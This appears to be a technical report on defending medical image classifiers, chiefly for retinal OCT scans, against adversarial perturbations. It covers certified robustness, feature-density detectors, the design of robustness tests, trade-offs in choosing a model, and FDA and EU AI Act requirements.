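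In an ordinary network, this bound is usually far too loose. K is the product of the limits for each layer, so 20 layers that can each double a distance give a K of about a million. Orthogonal layers avoid this problem because they rotate or reflect their input without changing its L2 length. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) used such layers to build BRONet in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, and trained it with a loss that increases the lead of the correct label for most images.

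A study from November 2026 adapts BRONet to photographs of the scalp taken through a magnifier. According to Business News This Week, the company EigenOrbit and dermatologists in Trieste used images from 143 patients to diagnose types of hair loss. Medical datasets are too small to train a certified network from scratch, and ordinary retraining weakens its Lipschitz bound. The study uses adapters that remain orthogonal whatever values their parameters take in training, so the bound stays the same.

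| Method of adapting BRONet | Accuracy | Certified accuracy at 36/255 | Certified accuracy at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal adapter | 80.4% | 63.8% | 20.4% |
| Retraining all weights | 82.5% | 35.6% | 0% |
| LoRA, a standard small adapter | 71.5% | 31.6% | 0% |

The adapter nearly doubled certified accuracy at the smaller radius and lowered ordinary accuracy by about two points. PGD and a targeted attack from AutoAttack found no label change within a certified radius. A correct proof guarantees that result, so the attacks were a check on the code. The team has not yet validated the results by patient on larger datasets.

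### What an L2 radius guarantees for each pixel

The announcement does not specify the norm, but the radii are almost certainly L2. Orthogonal layers preserve L2 length, and 36/255 and 108/255 are common L2 benchmarks for networks of this type. An L2 radius limits the length of the whole perturbation, so these values do not mean that every pixel can change by 36 or 108 grey levels.

If each of n pixels changes by a, the L2 length of the change is a√n. An L2 radius of r therefore guarantees an L-infinity budget of only r/√n. For a grey scan of 224 by 224 pixels, √n is 224, so a radius of 36/255 guarantees a budget of 36/224, or about 0.16 grey levels.

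| Input | Guaranteed change per pixel at L2 radius 36/255 | Guaranteed change per pixel at L2 radius 108/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28, one channel | 1.29 grey levels (0.0050) | 3.86 grey levels (0.0151) |
| 224 × 224, one channel | 0.16 grey levels (0.0006) | 0.48 grey levels (0.0019) |
| 224 × 224, copied into three channels | 0.09 grey levels (0.0004) | 0.28 grey levels (0.0011) |

At 224 by 224, all four values are below half a grey level, so rounding to an 8-bit file would erase a perturbation of that size. In an 8-bit file, the smaller radius, 36/255, covers a change of one level in at most 1,296 pixels, or 2.6% of a one-channel scan. An attack that changes every pixel by one level has an L2 size more than six times that radius. The network may still withstand the attack, but the certificate does not prove it. A guarantee for changes of two levels (0.0078) in every pixel would need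 an L2 radius of about 1.76, more than 12 times the smaller radius.

The announcement also lists slight rotation, a second photograph and recompression among the changes that can alter a diagnosis. A radius this small would rarely cover the first two. If a slight rotation changes the pixels of a 224 by 224 scan by a root-mean-square of 10 grey levels (0.039), the change has an L2 length of 2,240 grey levels, 62 times the smaller radius.

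A certificate also does not show that the label is correct. The program computes it for the scan it receives, which may already be an adversarial sample. If the clean scan lies within the certified radius of that sample, the classifier gives both the same label. If the attacker has changed the scan by more than that radius, the altered scan can receive a wrong label with a valid certificate.

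## Rejecting altered scans, and classifying those too close to clean ones

A detector placed in front of a classifier can reject scans that seem altered and send them to a doctor. Detectors work best when an attack has moved a scan's internal features far from those of clean scans. But a much smaller change can be enough to alter the label, and a detector accepts most scans changed that slightly. A defence therefore needs both a detector and robust training, so that the classifier correctly labels the altered scans that the detector accepts.

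### Modelling the features of clean scans

Here, features are the numbers that a network's last layer uses to compute the scores. ResNet-18, a small ResNet, produces 512 of them. Clean scans with the same label usually have similar features, but an adversarial sample often has features unlike those of the clean scans that share its new label.

A density-based detector uses this difference. The developer runs clean training scans through the network and fits a probability density to their features, usually one for each label. For each new scan, the program computes the features z and the predicted label, then rejects the scan if the density p(z) for that label is below a threshold. The developer can set the threshold on clean validation scans, for example to reject 5% of them. The diseased labels need densities too, because a detector fitted only to healthy scans would reject diseased scans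 as well as altered ones.

One common density is a Gaussian mixture:

p(z) = π₁N(z; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π_K N(z; μ_K, Σ_K).

Each N is a bell-shaped cloud centred at μ, and the covariance matrix Σ describes its width and tilt. The weights π add up to 1. Several clouds can describe a label whose scans vary, such as DME with small or large pockets of fluid. To fit the clouds, the program estimates how likely each scan is to belong to each one, recalculates the centres, shapes and weights from these estimates, and repeats both steps until the values barely change.

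Kernel density needs no clouds. It compares the new scan directly with every stored clean scan x′ of the same label:

KD(x) = the average over all x′ of exp(−‖z(x) − z(x′)‖² / σ²).

A stored scan at a distance of σ adds 0.37 to the sum, while one at 3σ adds about 0.0001, so the score is high only when many clean scans have similar features.

### Why altered medical images stood out

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, found that medical classifiers were easy to fool but the altered images were easy to detect. They used fundus photographs, chest X-rays and skin photographs, but no OCT scans. Each classifier was a pretrained ResNet-50 with two labels. PGD with an epsilon of 1/255, nominally one grey level, lowered accuracy on fundus photographs from 91.03% to zero. The images were on a scale from −1 to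 1, so the actual change may have been only half a grey level.

They then attacked the correctly labelled test images with FGSM, the basic iterative method, PGD and an L-infinity version of the Carlini-Wagner attack. They trained the detectors on about 80% of the images and tested them on the rest. One detector used kernel density. Another passed the features themselves to a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. A third used the features after rounding them to coarse values.

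The remaining detector used local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which is calculated from the distances r₁ to rₙ between a sample and its n nearest neighbours. LID is −1 divided by the average of ln(rᵢ/rₙ). If the four nearest neighbours lie at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, LID is 1.7. If they lie at 3.7, 3.8, 3.9 and 4.0, LID is 26, because none of them is much closer to the sample than the others.

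The table gives each detector's lowest AUC over the four attacks, for ranking altered images as more suspicious than clean ones.

| Detector | Fundus photographs | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 100.00% | 99.29% | 100.00% |
| Features with random forest | 99.97% | 99.97% | 98.65% |
| Rounded features | 98.87% | 87.63% | 86.53% |
| LID | 94.20% | 78.40% | 64.83% |

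On everyday photographs, detectors of this kind often scored below 80% against some of the same attacks. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to the network's deeper feature maps. A medical image activates only a small part of them, so a distortion elsewhere stands out more than it would in an everyday photograph, which activates a large part. They also mapped which regions of the image most influenced the output. In a photograph of a cat, the attack shifted the most influential region from the ear to the face, which is still part of the cat, while in medical images it shifted from the diseased area to regions irrelevant to the diagnosis.

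Their evidence that detectors work on unfamiliar attacks is weaker than it looks. A detector trained on FGSM or PGD samples scored 100% against the other attacks in every comparison. But the training and test sets for this experiment contained altered versions of the same images, so a detector could have learned to recognise the images. The skin test in the table also had only 107 images.

Ma and colleagues also caution that the attacks came from research on everyday photographs, and that attacks designed around the diseased regions of medical images might produce features that look normal.

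An AUC of 98% also does not mean that the detector catches 98% of attacks. If the scores of clean and altered images follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that rejects 5% of clean images catches 90% of altered ones at this AUC, and one that rejects 1% catches 72%.

*BenchReAD* (2025) shows how much the threshold matters on OCT scans, although its detectors are built to detect disease rather than attacks. On Kermany's scans, the detector PatchCore had a nearly perfect AUC for CNV. At its fixed threshold, it flagged every DME scan but also 18.4% of normal ones. The detector DDAD-ASR flagged 99.6% of DME scans and 93.6% of normal ones, too many for it to be useful in a clinic.

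### Why near-clean samples pass

A near-clean sample is an adversarial sample whose features lie within the range of clean scans. An example with one feature shows why such samples pass a detector. Suppose the feature's values on clean scans follow a standard normal distribution, N(0,1). A detector set to reject 5% of clean scans then rejects any value below −1.96 or above 1.96, and accepts any adversarial sample whose value lies between those limits.

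If an attack adds 3 to the feature, the values follow N(3,1). The detector then rejects any scan whose original value was above −1.04, which is 85% of them. If the attack adds only 0.5, the detector rejects scans whose original value was above 1.46 or below −2.46. These make up 8% of the altered scans, barely more than the 5% of clean scans it rejects.

| Shift in the feature | Caught when 1% of clean scans are rejected | Caught at 5% | Caught at 20% |
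|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 8% | 25% |
| 1 | 6% | 17% | 40% |
| 2 | 28% | 52% | 76% |
| 3 | 66% | 85% | 96% |

A detector with a threshold low enough to reject a fifth of all clean scans still misses three quarters of the scans with a shift of 0.5.

A shift this small can still change a diagnosis. Suppose the classifier reports drusen when the feature exceeds 1.5 and normal otherwise. A healthy scan with a value of 1.2 is correctly labelled normal, but a shift of 0.5 raises the value to 1.7 and changes the label to drusen. The detector accepts the altered scan because many clean scans have values as high as 1.7.

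Real detectors use many features, which can make altered scans easier or harder to catch. Suppose a detector adds up the squares of 512 independent features, each distributed as N(0,1) on clean scans, and its threshold is set to reject the 5% of clean scans with the highest totals. If an attack shifts every feature by 0.5, the detector catches about 97% of altered scans, because the small shifts add up. If the attack shifts only one feature, by 3, the detector catches about 9%, because ordinary variation in the other 511 hides the change. The detectors that Ma and colleagues tested probably benefited from shifts adding up across many features, since the attacks disturbed features over wide areas of the image.

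*Self-Ensembling Vision Transformer (SEViT) for Robust Medical Image Classification* (2022) adds classifiers to the early blocks of a vision transformer and treats disagreement among their labels and the final label as a sign of attack. On real fundus photographs and chest X-rays, detection was again poor when the perturbation budget was small, but many of those perturbations had failed to fool an ordinary transformer, so accepting them did no harm. When the test included only attacks that had changed the ordinary transformer's label, the average AUC was 0.93 for four multi-step attacks, but only 0.76 for FGSM on fundus photographs.

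According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a detector trained on FGSM samples made with one epsilon tended to miss those made with another, especially a smaller one. A density fitted only to clean scans doesn't depend on a particular attack, but it cannot separate altered scans from clean ones when their features overlap.

### A combined defence for OCT scans

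In 2020, Li and colleagues combined a density-based detector with a classifier trained to handle the samples the detector accepts. From a copy of Kermany's set with 84,495 scans, they randomly drew 4,000 labelled scans for training, 1,000 to use without their labels and 1,000 for testing. Each group had equal numbers of the four labels. They do not mention keeping each patient's scans in a single group. If patients in the test group also had scans in the other groups, this could have raised the classifier's accuracy and made clean test scans more similar to those used to build the detector.

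They started with a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it for ten passes in batches of 64. The labelled scans received ordinary adversarial training, with one FGSM sample for every clean scan. For an unlabelled scan, the program first recorded the network's own prediction as a pseudo-label. It then made an adversarial sample from the scan and trained the network to give that sample the pseudo-label. This is semi-supervised adversarial training, and its total loss is

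L = L_labelled + λ · L_unlabelled, with λ = 5.

Each term is an average over its own scans. With 4,000 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled scans, the formula gives each unlabelled scan 20 times the weight of a labelled one. The method saves doctors' time because nobody has to label the extra scans. But a network with 91% accuracy gives about 90 of 1,000 scans a wrong pseudo-label and then learns to keep those labels under attack.

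After training, they fitted a Gaussian mixture for each label to the features of the 4,000 clean training scans. A covariance matrix for 512 features contains 131,328 separate numbers, and each label has only 1,000 scans, far too few to estimate them reliably. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix keeps the calculation stable but does not make up for the lack of data.

Li and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training, adversarial training on the labelled scans alone, and guided complement entropy (GCE), a loss meant to widen the gaps between labels without using adversarial samples. The main attack was ten-step PGD with full access to the classifier.

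To judge the whole system, they counted three kinds of failure:

risk = (accepted clean scans with a wrong label + rejected clean scans + accepted adversarial samples with a wrong label) / number of test scans.

Rejecting an altered scan adds nothing to the risk, and neither does accepting one and labelling it correctly. The test uses 1,000 clean scans and 1,000 altered ones but divides the number of failures by 1,000, so the risk can be as high as 2. All failures count equally, regardless of the consequences for the patient or how rare attacks are in practice.

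The paper tabulates risk and accuracy under attack but not clean accuracy, which can be calculated from the risk. Without a detector, the risk is the share of clean scans labeled wrongly plus the share of altered scans labeled wrongly. For ordinary training, this risk is 0.965. PGD leaves 11.5% of labels correct, so altered scans contribute 0.885. The remaining 0.080 comes from clean scans, which implies a clean accuracy of 92.0%.

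| Training | Clean accuracy, derived | Accuracy under PGD | Risk without detector | Risk with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Epsilon 0.005 (1.3 grey levels)* | | | | |
| Ordinary | 92.0% | 11.5% | 0.965 | 0.892 |
| GCE | 94.0% | 0.3% | 1.057 | 0.713 |
| Adversarial | 93.3% | 42% | 0.647 | 0.634 |
| Semi-supervised adversarial | 91.3% | 86.4% | 0.223 | 0.215 |
| *Epsilon 0.01 (2.6 grey levels)* | | | | |
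| Semi-supervised adversarial | 91.3% | 17.5% | 0.912 | 0.450 |

The two rows for semi-supervised training give the same derived clean accuracy, as they should. The figure for GCE is less certain because its 0.3% accuracy under attack implies 997 wrong labels, but the paper elsewhere reports 970 successful attacks. Using 970 would put GCE's clean accuracy at 91.3%.

The derived clean accuracies differ by less than three percentage points, and each has a margin of error of nearly two points. Under PGD at 0.005, accuracy ranges from 0.3% to 86.4%. The one classifier that resists this attack well has the lowest derived clean accuracy.

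### Which part does the work

At an epsilon of 0.005 (1.3 grey levels), almost all of the reduction in risk comes from the change in training. Replacing ordinary training with semi-supervised adversarial training cuts the risk from 0.965 to 0.223. Adding the detector cuts it only to 0.215, which is 8 fewer failures per 1,000 clean scans and their altered copies.

The detector had little room to improve the results, because the attack probably caused few new errors. The classifier mislabelled 136 of the altered scans, but it also mislabelled 87 of the clean ones. An untargeted attack seldom corrects an error, so most of those 87 scans are probably among the 136, which would leave only about 49 errors caused by the attack.

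Under the risk formula, a clean scan with a wrong label counts as one failure whether the detector accepts or rejects it. The risk therefore changes only when the detector catches an adversarial sample with a wrong label, which removes a failure, or rejects a clean scan with a correct label, which adds one. A net gain of 8 could mean that the detector caught 8 adversarial errors and rejected no correctly labeled clean scans, or that it caught 58 and rejected 50. Li and colleagues do not report either count or the threshold.

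At a perturbation of 0.01 (2.6 grey levels), the classifier's accuracy falls to 17.5%, and the detector helps much more. It reduces the risk from 0.912 to 0.450, a net reduction of 462 failures, so it must have caught at least 462 of the 825 adversarial samples with wrong labels, or 56%. The larger perturbations evidently moved many scans' features out of the clean range. As many as 363 wrong labels may still have passed, over a third of all the altered scans, so the paper seems to overstate this robustness in calling it striking.

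The detector helped some classifiers much more than others. With plain adversarial training, PGD at 0.005 caused 580 wrong labels, and the detector's net gain was only 13. With GCE, which left almost no labels correct, the net gain was 344. Adversarial training stopped the easiest perturbations from fooling the classifier. It seems that either the remaining ones were hard to detect at the chosen threshold, or the detector rejected nearly as many correctly classified clean scans as it caught errors.

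Accuracy rose from 42% with plain adversarial training to 86.4% with the semi-supervised version, a surprisingly large gain for 1,000 extra scans. Li and colleagues attribute the plain version's weakness to a shortage of labels. But the semi-supervised version also added a loss on adversarial samples with a weight of 5, which makes parameter updates larger and shifts them towards stability. A fair control would give the adversarial loss on the labelled scans the same extra weight, or add the true labels of the 1,000 extra scans. Without such a control, the experiment shows that the whole method worked at this budget, but not that the unlabelled scans were the reason.

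Accuracy falls from 86.4% at a budget of 1.3 grey levels to 17.5% at 2.6, but the table has no row for budgets in between, such as two grey levels (0.0078). Ten-step PGD is also a fairly short attack, so both figures are upper limits on accuracy at those budgets.

### Detection scores with different class ratios

The paper also reports the detector's AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall is the share of altered scans that the detector catches, and precision is the share of rejected scans that are actually altered. AUPRC summarizes precision across all levels of recall and has a maximum of 1.

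Precision depends on how many altered scans the test contains. Suppose a detector catches 90% of altered scans and rejects 5% of clean ones. In a test with 1,000 clean and 885 altered scans, it rejects about 797 altered and 50 clean scans, for a precision of 94%. With 1,000 clean and 136 altered scans, the same detector rejects about 122 altered and 50 clean scans, and its precision falls to 71%.

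Li and colleagues included only successful attacks in this test, so the ratio of altered to clean scans differed for every classifier. A detector that guesses at random has an AUPRC equal to the share of scans in the class it is looking for. The paper does not specify whether that class is the altered or the clean scans, so the table gives the random-guess AUPRC for each.

| Training | Successful attacks | AUPRC | Random guessing, looking for altered scans | Random guessing, looking for clean scans |
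|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 885 | 0.852 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| GCE | 970 | 0.927 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Adversarial | 580 | 0.892 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Semi-supervised adversarial | 136 | 0.973 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

If the score measures how well the detector finds altered scans, the semi-supervised classifier's 0.973 is excellent, because random guessing would score only 0.12. If it measures how well the detector finds clean scans, guessing would score 0.88. The semi-supervised classifier would then be about 78% of the way from guessing to a perfect score, compared with 85% for GCE, and it would rank first because of the class ratio. Either way, the four scores are not directly comparable.

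*Medical Aegis* (2021), a defence for fundus photographs and chest X-rays, avoids this problem by setting the threshold so that the detector rejects 10% of clean images, then reporting the share of attacks caught. That share does not depend on how many altered images the test contains. For a busy clinic, 10% may be too many, since a doctor would have to read the rejected scans, but a tester can use the same method at 1% or 5%.

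The evidence is also limited because the attacks were designed to mislead the classifier without accounting for the detector. Detectors generally do worse against attackers who know about them, and *MeetSafe* (Stenhuis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls current ones ineffective against white-box attacks. The risks of 0.215 and 0.450 therefore apply to an attacker who knows the classifier's weights but doesn't know there is a detector.

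### Later detectors

RAD-IoMT, which Rahman, Pal and colleagues published in 2025, also puts a detector in front of an OCT classifier, but the detector learns from attacked images instead of fitting a density to clean ones. According to Qasaimeh and colleagues, the detector is a transformer with two outputs, clean and attacked. It passes the images it labels clean to VGG-16, which has 138 million weights. Rahman and colleagues tested the system on OCT scans, skin images and chest X-rays. The detector's accuracy was between 92% and 95%, and the classifier's was between 86% and 97%.

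The detector's accuracy combines missed attacks with rejected clean scans, so it depends on the proportion of altered scans in the test. If a test contained four altered copies of each clean scan, a program that rejected everything would score 80%. The four attacks are FGSM, PGD, AGN and AUN, and the last two add random noise, Gaussian and uniform respectively. Random noise rarely changes the classifier's label, so detecting it is little evidence of how well the detector handles near-clean samples.

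Qasaimeh and colleagues object that running two large networks takes a lot of computation and that the detector is a single point of failure, because the classifier has no protection once the detector accepts an altered scan. For example, suppose PGD would change the label of every scan and the detector misses 5% of the altered scans. An undefended classifier would then mislabel 50 scans per 1,000 attacks. If adversarial training let the classifier label four fifths of those scans correctly, 10 errors would remain. Adversarial training may be particularly useful here because detectors tend to miss the samples whose features change least.

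Searches up to December 2026 found no newer detector with results on OCT scans. The nearest recent work is *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026), which used chest X-rays, brain scans and fundus photographs. Its method needs no second network. It adds weak random noise to the image, runs the original and noisy versions through the classifier, and rejects the image if the score changes by more than twice the standard deviation of the change that the same noise causes on clean images.

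Noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 (7.7 grey levels) worked best. Across three networks, three datasets and four attacks, the method detected an average of 94.8% of altered images and rejected 3.0% of clean ones. Fundus photographs had the lowest average detection rate for every network, and the method detected only 81.7% of the FGSM samples made from them for a ResNet. Each classifier had only two labels, so the rule would need adapting for Kermany's dataset, which has four.

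Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska reason that weak noise disrupts the perturbation while leaving the image almost intact, but this cannot be true of every classifier. In the linear example with 50,176 weights of equal size, a perturbation of 0.01 (2.6 grey levels) shifts the score by 0.5, and noise of 0.03 then moves it by only about 0.007, so the perturbation keeps nearly all of its effect. The method must therefore rely on the nonlinearity of deep networks. Many adversarial samples lie in small regions that the network mislabels, and noise pushes them out. Adversarial training may remove many of these regions, so a developer who combines the two has to test the detector again on the retrained classifier. OCT scans also contain speckle, and nobody has shown how well the method separates clean from altered scans when the image is already grainy.

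### Testing the detector and the classifier together

Separate scores for the detector and the classifier can hide a failure of the combined system. The number that matters for security is the share of attacked scans that the system accepts and labels wrongly. It can be highest at a middling perturbation, which is large enough to change the label but too small for the detector to notice. These figures are invented:

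| Size of the change in grey levels (0 to 1 scale) | Wrong label | Share of these accepted | Accepted with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 95% | 8% |
| 1 (0.0039) | 12% | 92% | 11% |
| 2 (0.0078) | 50% | 76% | 38% |
| 4 (0.0157) | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| 8 (0.031) | 100% | 2% | 2% |

A budget of eight levels also allows a change of two, so at least 38% of scans can be accepted with a wrong label at that budget. A tester who tried only changes of one and eight levels would find at most 11%, and might conclude that the system becomes safer as the budget grows. Testers should attack each scan at several sizes up to the budget and count the scan as a failure if any attempt leads to an accepted wrong label.

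The threshold has to stay fixed throughout. A developer can set it on clean scans from validation patients, then report the share of clean test scans rejected for each label. A detector that rejects 5% of clean scans overall could reject 2% of normal scans and 14% of drusen scans. The overall rate would look acceptable, but many patients with early disease would be sent for a second reading.

The same test should include scans with ordinary defects. Blur, low contrast or a different make of instrument can move a scan's features further than an attack of one grey level does, so a density fitted to Spectralis scans may reject many genuine scans from a Cirrus. Some of those rejections are useful, because the classifier may be unreliable on such scans too. The tester can find out how many by checking how often the classifier would have labelled the rejected scans correctly.

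## Reporting the results and deciding whether the classifier is fit for use

A reader can judge an attack test only if the report gives enough detail to repeat it. Whether a clinic should use the classifier depends on the test results, how often someone is likely to alter a scan, and how much harm each kind of error does.

### What a report has to contain

The entries below are invented, but each is specific enough for another tester to repeat the work.

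| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Scans | 1,000 test scans from 633 patients, none of them in the training or validation data; no duplicate files |
| Preprocessing | 224 by 224 pixels, one grey channel copied into three, normalization inside the model |
| Attacker | Knows the classifier's weights and the detector; wants any wrong label, or "normal" for CNV and DME scans |
| Budget | L-infinity, 0.0078 (2 grey levels), checked after saving as 8-bit files |
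| Attacks | PGD with 100 steps of ε/10 and five random starts, on the cross-entropy loss and on the raw scores; AutoAttack with three wrong labels and 5,000 queries; images transferred from two substitute networks |
| Counting rule | A scan counts as correct only if every attack fails on it |
| Detector | Threshold set on clean validation scans and then fixed; gradient attacks also try to lower the detector's score |
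| Versions | Software release, hash of the weights file, random seeds, version of the attack library |

The clean and attacked results should come from the same patients, with a row for each label. Counts are more useful than percentages alone, because a reader can calculate margins of error from them. These figures are also invented:

| Label (250 scans each) | Correct, clean | Correct, attacked | Clean scans rejected by the detector | Attacked scans accepted with a wrong label |
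|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNV | 240 | 205 | 8 | 30 |
| DME | 236 | 195 | 10 | 38 |
| Drusen | 196 | 110 | 24 | 105 |
| Normal | 238 | 200 | 8 | 35 |
| Total | 910 | 710 | 50 | 208 |

The two "correct" columns describe the classifier without the detector. Its clean accuracy is 91.0% and its robust accuracy is at most 71.0%, with a margin of error of 2.8 to 3.5 points, depending on how similar results are within each patient. For drusen, robust accuracy is 44.0%, plus or minus about 6 points. The complete system accepts 42% of attacked drusen scans with a wrong label.

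The number of clean scans the detector rejects matters because clean scans are likely to be far more common than altered ones. Suppose a clinic takes 10,000 scans a year, an attacker alters 10 of them, and the detector catches 90% of altered scans while rejecting 5% of clean ones. Doctors would have to read about 509 rejected scans to find 9 altered ones.

### How the attack rate affects the choice of model

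If an attacker alters a share p of all scans, the expected error is

(1 − p) × clean error + p × attacked error.

In error rates derived from the experiment by Li and colleagues, classifier A mislabels 6.7% of clean scans and 58.0% of scans attacked at a budget of 0.005 (1.3 grey levels). Classifier B mislabels 8.7% of clean scans and 13.6% of scans attacked at the same budget.

| Share of scans altered | Expected error, A | Expected error, B |
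|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.7% | 8.7% |
| 1% | 7.2% | 8.7% |
| 4.3% | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| 10% | 11.8% | 9.2% |

B's error rate is 2.0 percentage points higher than A's on clean scans and 44.4 points lower on attacked ones. If p is the fraction of scans that are attacked, the expected error rates are equal when 2.0 × (1 − p) = 44.4 × p, so p = 2.0/46.4, or about 4.3%. B is the better choice when more than 4.3% of scans are attacked.

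The threshold is uncertain because the difference of 2.0 points between the two clean results is within sampling error. With 1,000 scans, and treating the results as separate samples, the margin of error is about 2.3 points. If the true difference were zero, B would be better at any attack rate above zero. If it were 4.3 points, the threshold would be nearly 9%. Because both classifiers labelled the same scans, comparing their results scan by scan could narrow this range. If both mislabelled at least 25 of the same scans, the margin would fall below 2.0 points.

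The threshold also depends on the budget. At 0.01 (2.6 grey levels), B mislabels 82.5% of attacked scans. A can mislabel at most 100%, so B's advantage is at most 17.5 percentage points and the threshold is at least 10.3%. The case for B is therefore weaker against an attacker who can use the larger budget, even though that attacker is more dangerous.

Nobody has a good estimate of p for OCT, since there is no confirmed attack on a working diagnostic system. In a clinic with 10,000 scans a year, the 4.3% threshold is 430 altered scans. A fraudster who alters the scans of a few chosen patients would never reach that number, but an intruder who alters every scan on its way to the classifier would reach it in 16 days. In that time, A would mislabel 58% of scans and B about 14%. A clinic may reasonably accept B's two extra errors per 100 clean scans to reduce the errors during such an attack,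 even if it expects the share of altered scans over the year to stay below the threshold.

### When a missed disease counts for more than a false alarm

The calculation so far treats all errors alike. To weight them, count each false alarm as 1 and each missed disease as w, then use the weighted totals in place of the error rates. The threshold becomes

p = B's extra cost on clean scans / (B's extra cost on clean scans + A's extra cost on attacked scans).

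Suppose a missed disease counts as much as ten false alarms, and half of the clinic's scans show disease. The total error rates stay the same, but the threshold now depends on how much of each difference between A and B comes from missed disease and how much from false alarms.

| B's extra errors on clean scans | A's extra errors on attacked scans | Attack rate above which B is better |
|---|---|---|
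| False alarms | Missed disease | 0.4% |
| Missed disease | Missed disease | 4.3% |
| False alarms | False alarms | 4.3% |
| Missed disease | False alarms | 31% |

Which row applies depends partly on the attacker's motive, since an insurer would gain from hidden disease and a doctor paid per procedure would gain from false alarms. Errors on clean images also need to be separated by type. If robust training lowers B's accuracy by two points because it makes B miss early drusen, B is much harder to justify than if the extra errors only send more healthy patients for a second reading.

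Real differences will usually involve both kinds of error. Confusing CNV with DME needs its own weight because it is neither a missed disease nor a false alarm. Doctors should set the weights before seeing the results, so that a developer cannot choose weights that favour a preferred model.

### FDA guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covers these risks in two documents. One, a January 2025 draft titled *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, describes what manufacturers should submit when they seek permission to sell a device that uses AI. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the draft recommends formats for performance validation, labelling and model cards, which are short standard descriptions of a model.

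According to Faegre Drinker's *FDA makes draft guidance available on lifecycle management and marketing submission recommendations*, the cybersecurity section of the FDA's draft guidance lists model evasion, data poisoning and performance drift among the risks to address. Model evasion, which includes adversarial samples, means altering an input so that the model makes a mistake. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the training data. The validation section covers software version history and how the combined performance of doctor and device affects study design.

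The draft was on the FDA's lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalizing it is now one of the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. News searches up to early December 2026 found no final version.

The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) is final, and the current version dates from 3 February 2026. It covers devices that contain software, whether or not they connect to a network. Its topics include threat modelling, security testing, authentication, data integrity and logging. The recommendations are not binding, but section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act imposes legal duties on manufacturers of "cyber devices", broadly those with software that can connect to the internet. These manufacturers must have processes that give reasonable assurance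 of cybersecurity and must provide a list of software components.

Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* lists authenticity, integrity and authorization among the security objectives for cyber devices. It also points manufacturers to CR515:2025, the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation's document on threat modelling for medical devices that use machine learning.

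Neither FDA document appears to set a minimum robust accuracy or a standard perturbation budget. A manufacturer therefore has to choose and justify a threat model, and a reviewer has to judge whether the attacks were strong enough.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to and control attacks that use adversarial samples, which are inputs designed to cause a mistake. These measures could include a robustly trained classifier and a detector.

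Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but it gives no number for robustness, no perturbation budget and no list of attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines the difficulties of putting these provisions into practice and aims to inform the development of those benchmarks and methods. Providers must declare accuracy in the instructions for use, and Article 13 requires them to include the robustness and cybersecurity levels they tested.

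These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. An OCT classifier falls under the high-risk rules if medical device law requires an outside body to assess it, as is usual for diagnostic software.

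Two other provisions could reduce the effect of Article 15 on OCT software. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit the AI Act's requirements because product law already gives equal or better protection. It could limit parts of Article 15 in this way, as long as the overall level of protection does not fall.

The other provision exempts systems already on the market before the start date unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a type and model, not just the units already sold, so a manufacturer that first sells a classifier in July 2028 could keep selling new copies of the same design without meeting Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. It is unclear whether adversarial retraining would count as a significant change and so make an exempt classifier subject to the full set of duties.

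### Signed files and access control

A stored hash exposes tampering unless the attacker can also replace the hash. A digital signature makes such a replacement detectable. The scanner hashes each new scan and signs the hash with a secret key. Before accepting the scan, the classifier's software checks the signature with the matching public key. An attacker can compute a new hash for an altered scan but cannot produce a valid signature without the secret key.

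A signature works equally well at every perturbation budget, unlike a detector that examines features. It therefore catches samples with very small perturbations, and it does not wrongly reject scans because of speckle, blur or an unusual disease.

Cropping or recompressing a scan changes the file and invalidates its signature, so the software should check the signature on the original and then do the cropping itself. An attacker who controls that software can still alter the image after the check, and one who controls the scanner's reconstruction software can alter it before the scanner signs it. An attacker who steals the signing key can sign an altered scan. A valid signature does not prove that the scan belongs to the right patient unless it covers the patient's identity and the examination date as well as the pixels.

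Access control limits who can change files, replace the model or send it queries. Query limits and logs can expose a long search like Koga and Takemoto's, but not an attack prepared on a substitute network. An attacker who uses a substitute network still has to get the altered scan into the system.

Passwords and permissions also don't stop people who have a legitimate reason to handle the scans, and many plausible attackers do. Signatures protect better against these attackers, because permission to open or edit a file does not give them the scanner's secret key.

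### A clinician's review of the scan

A doctor can catch a wrong label without noticing the perturbation. A change of one or two grey levels leaves the anatomy visible, so a doctor who sees a pocket of fluid in a scan labelled "normal" can reject the label. A doctor who sees the label first may defer to it, so it is safer for doctors to record their own reading before the software shows its result.

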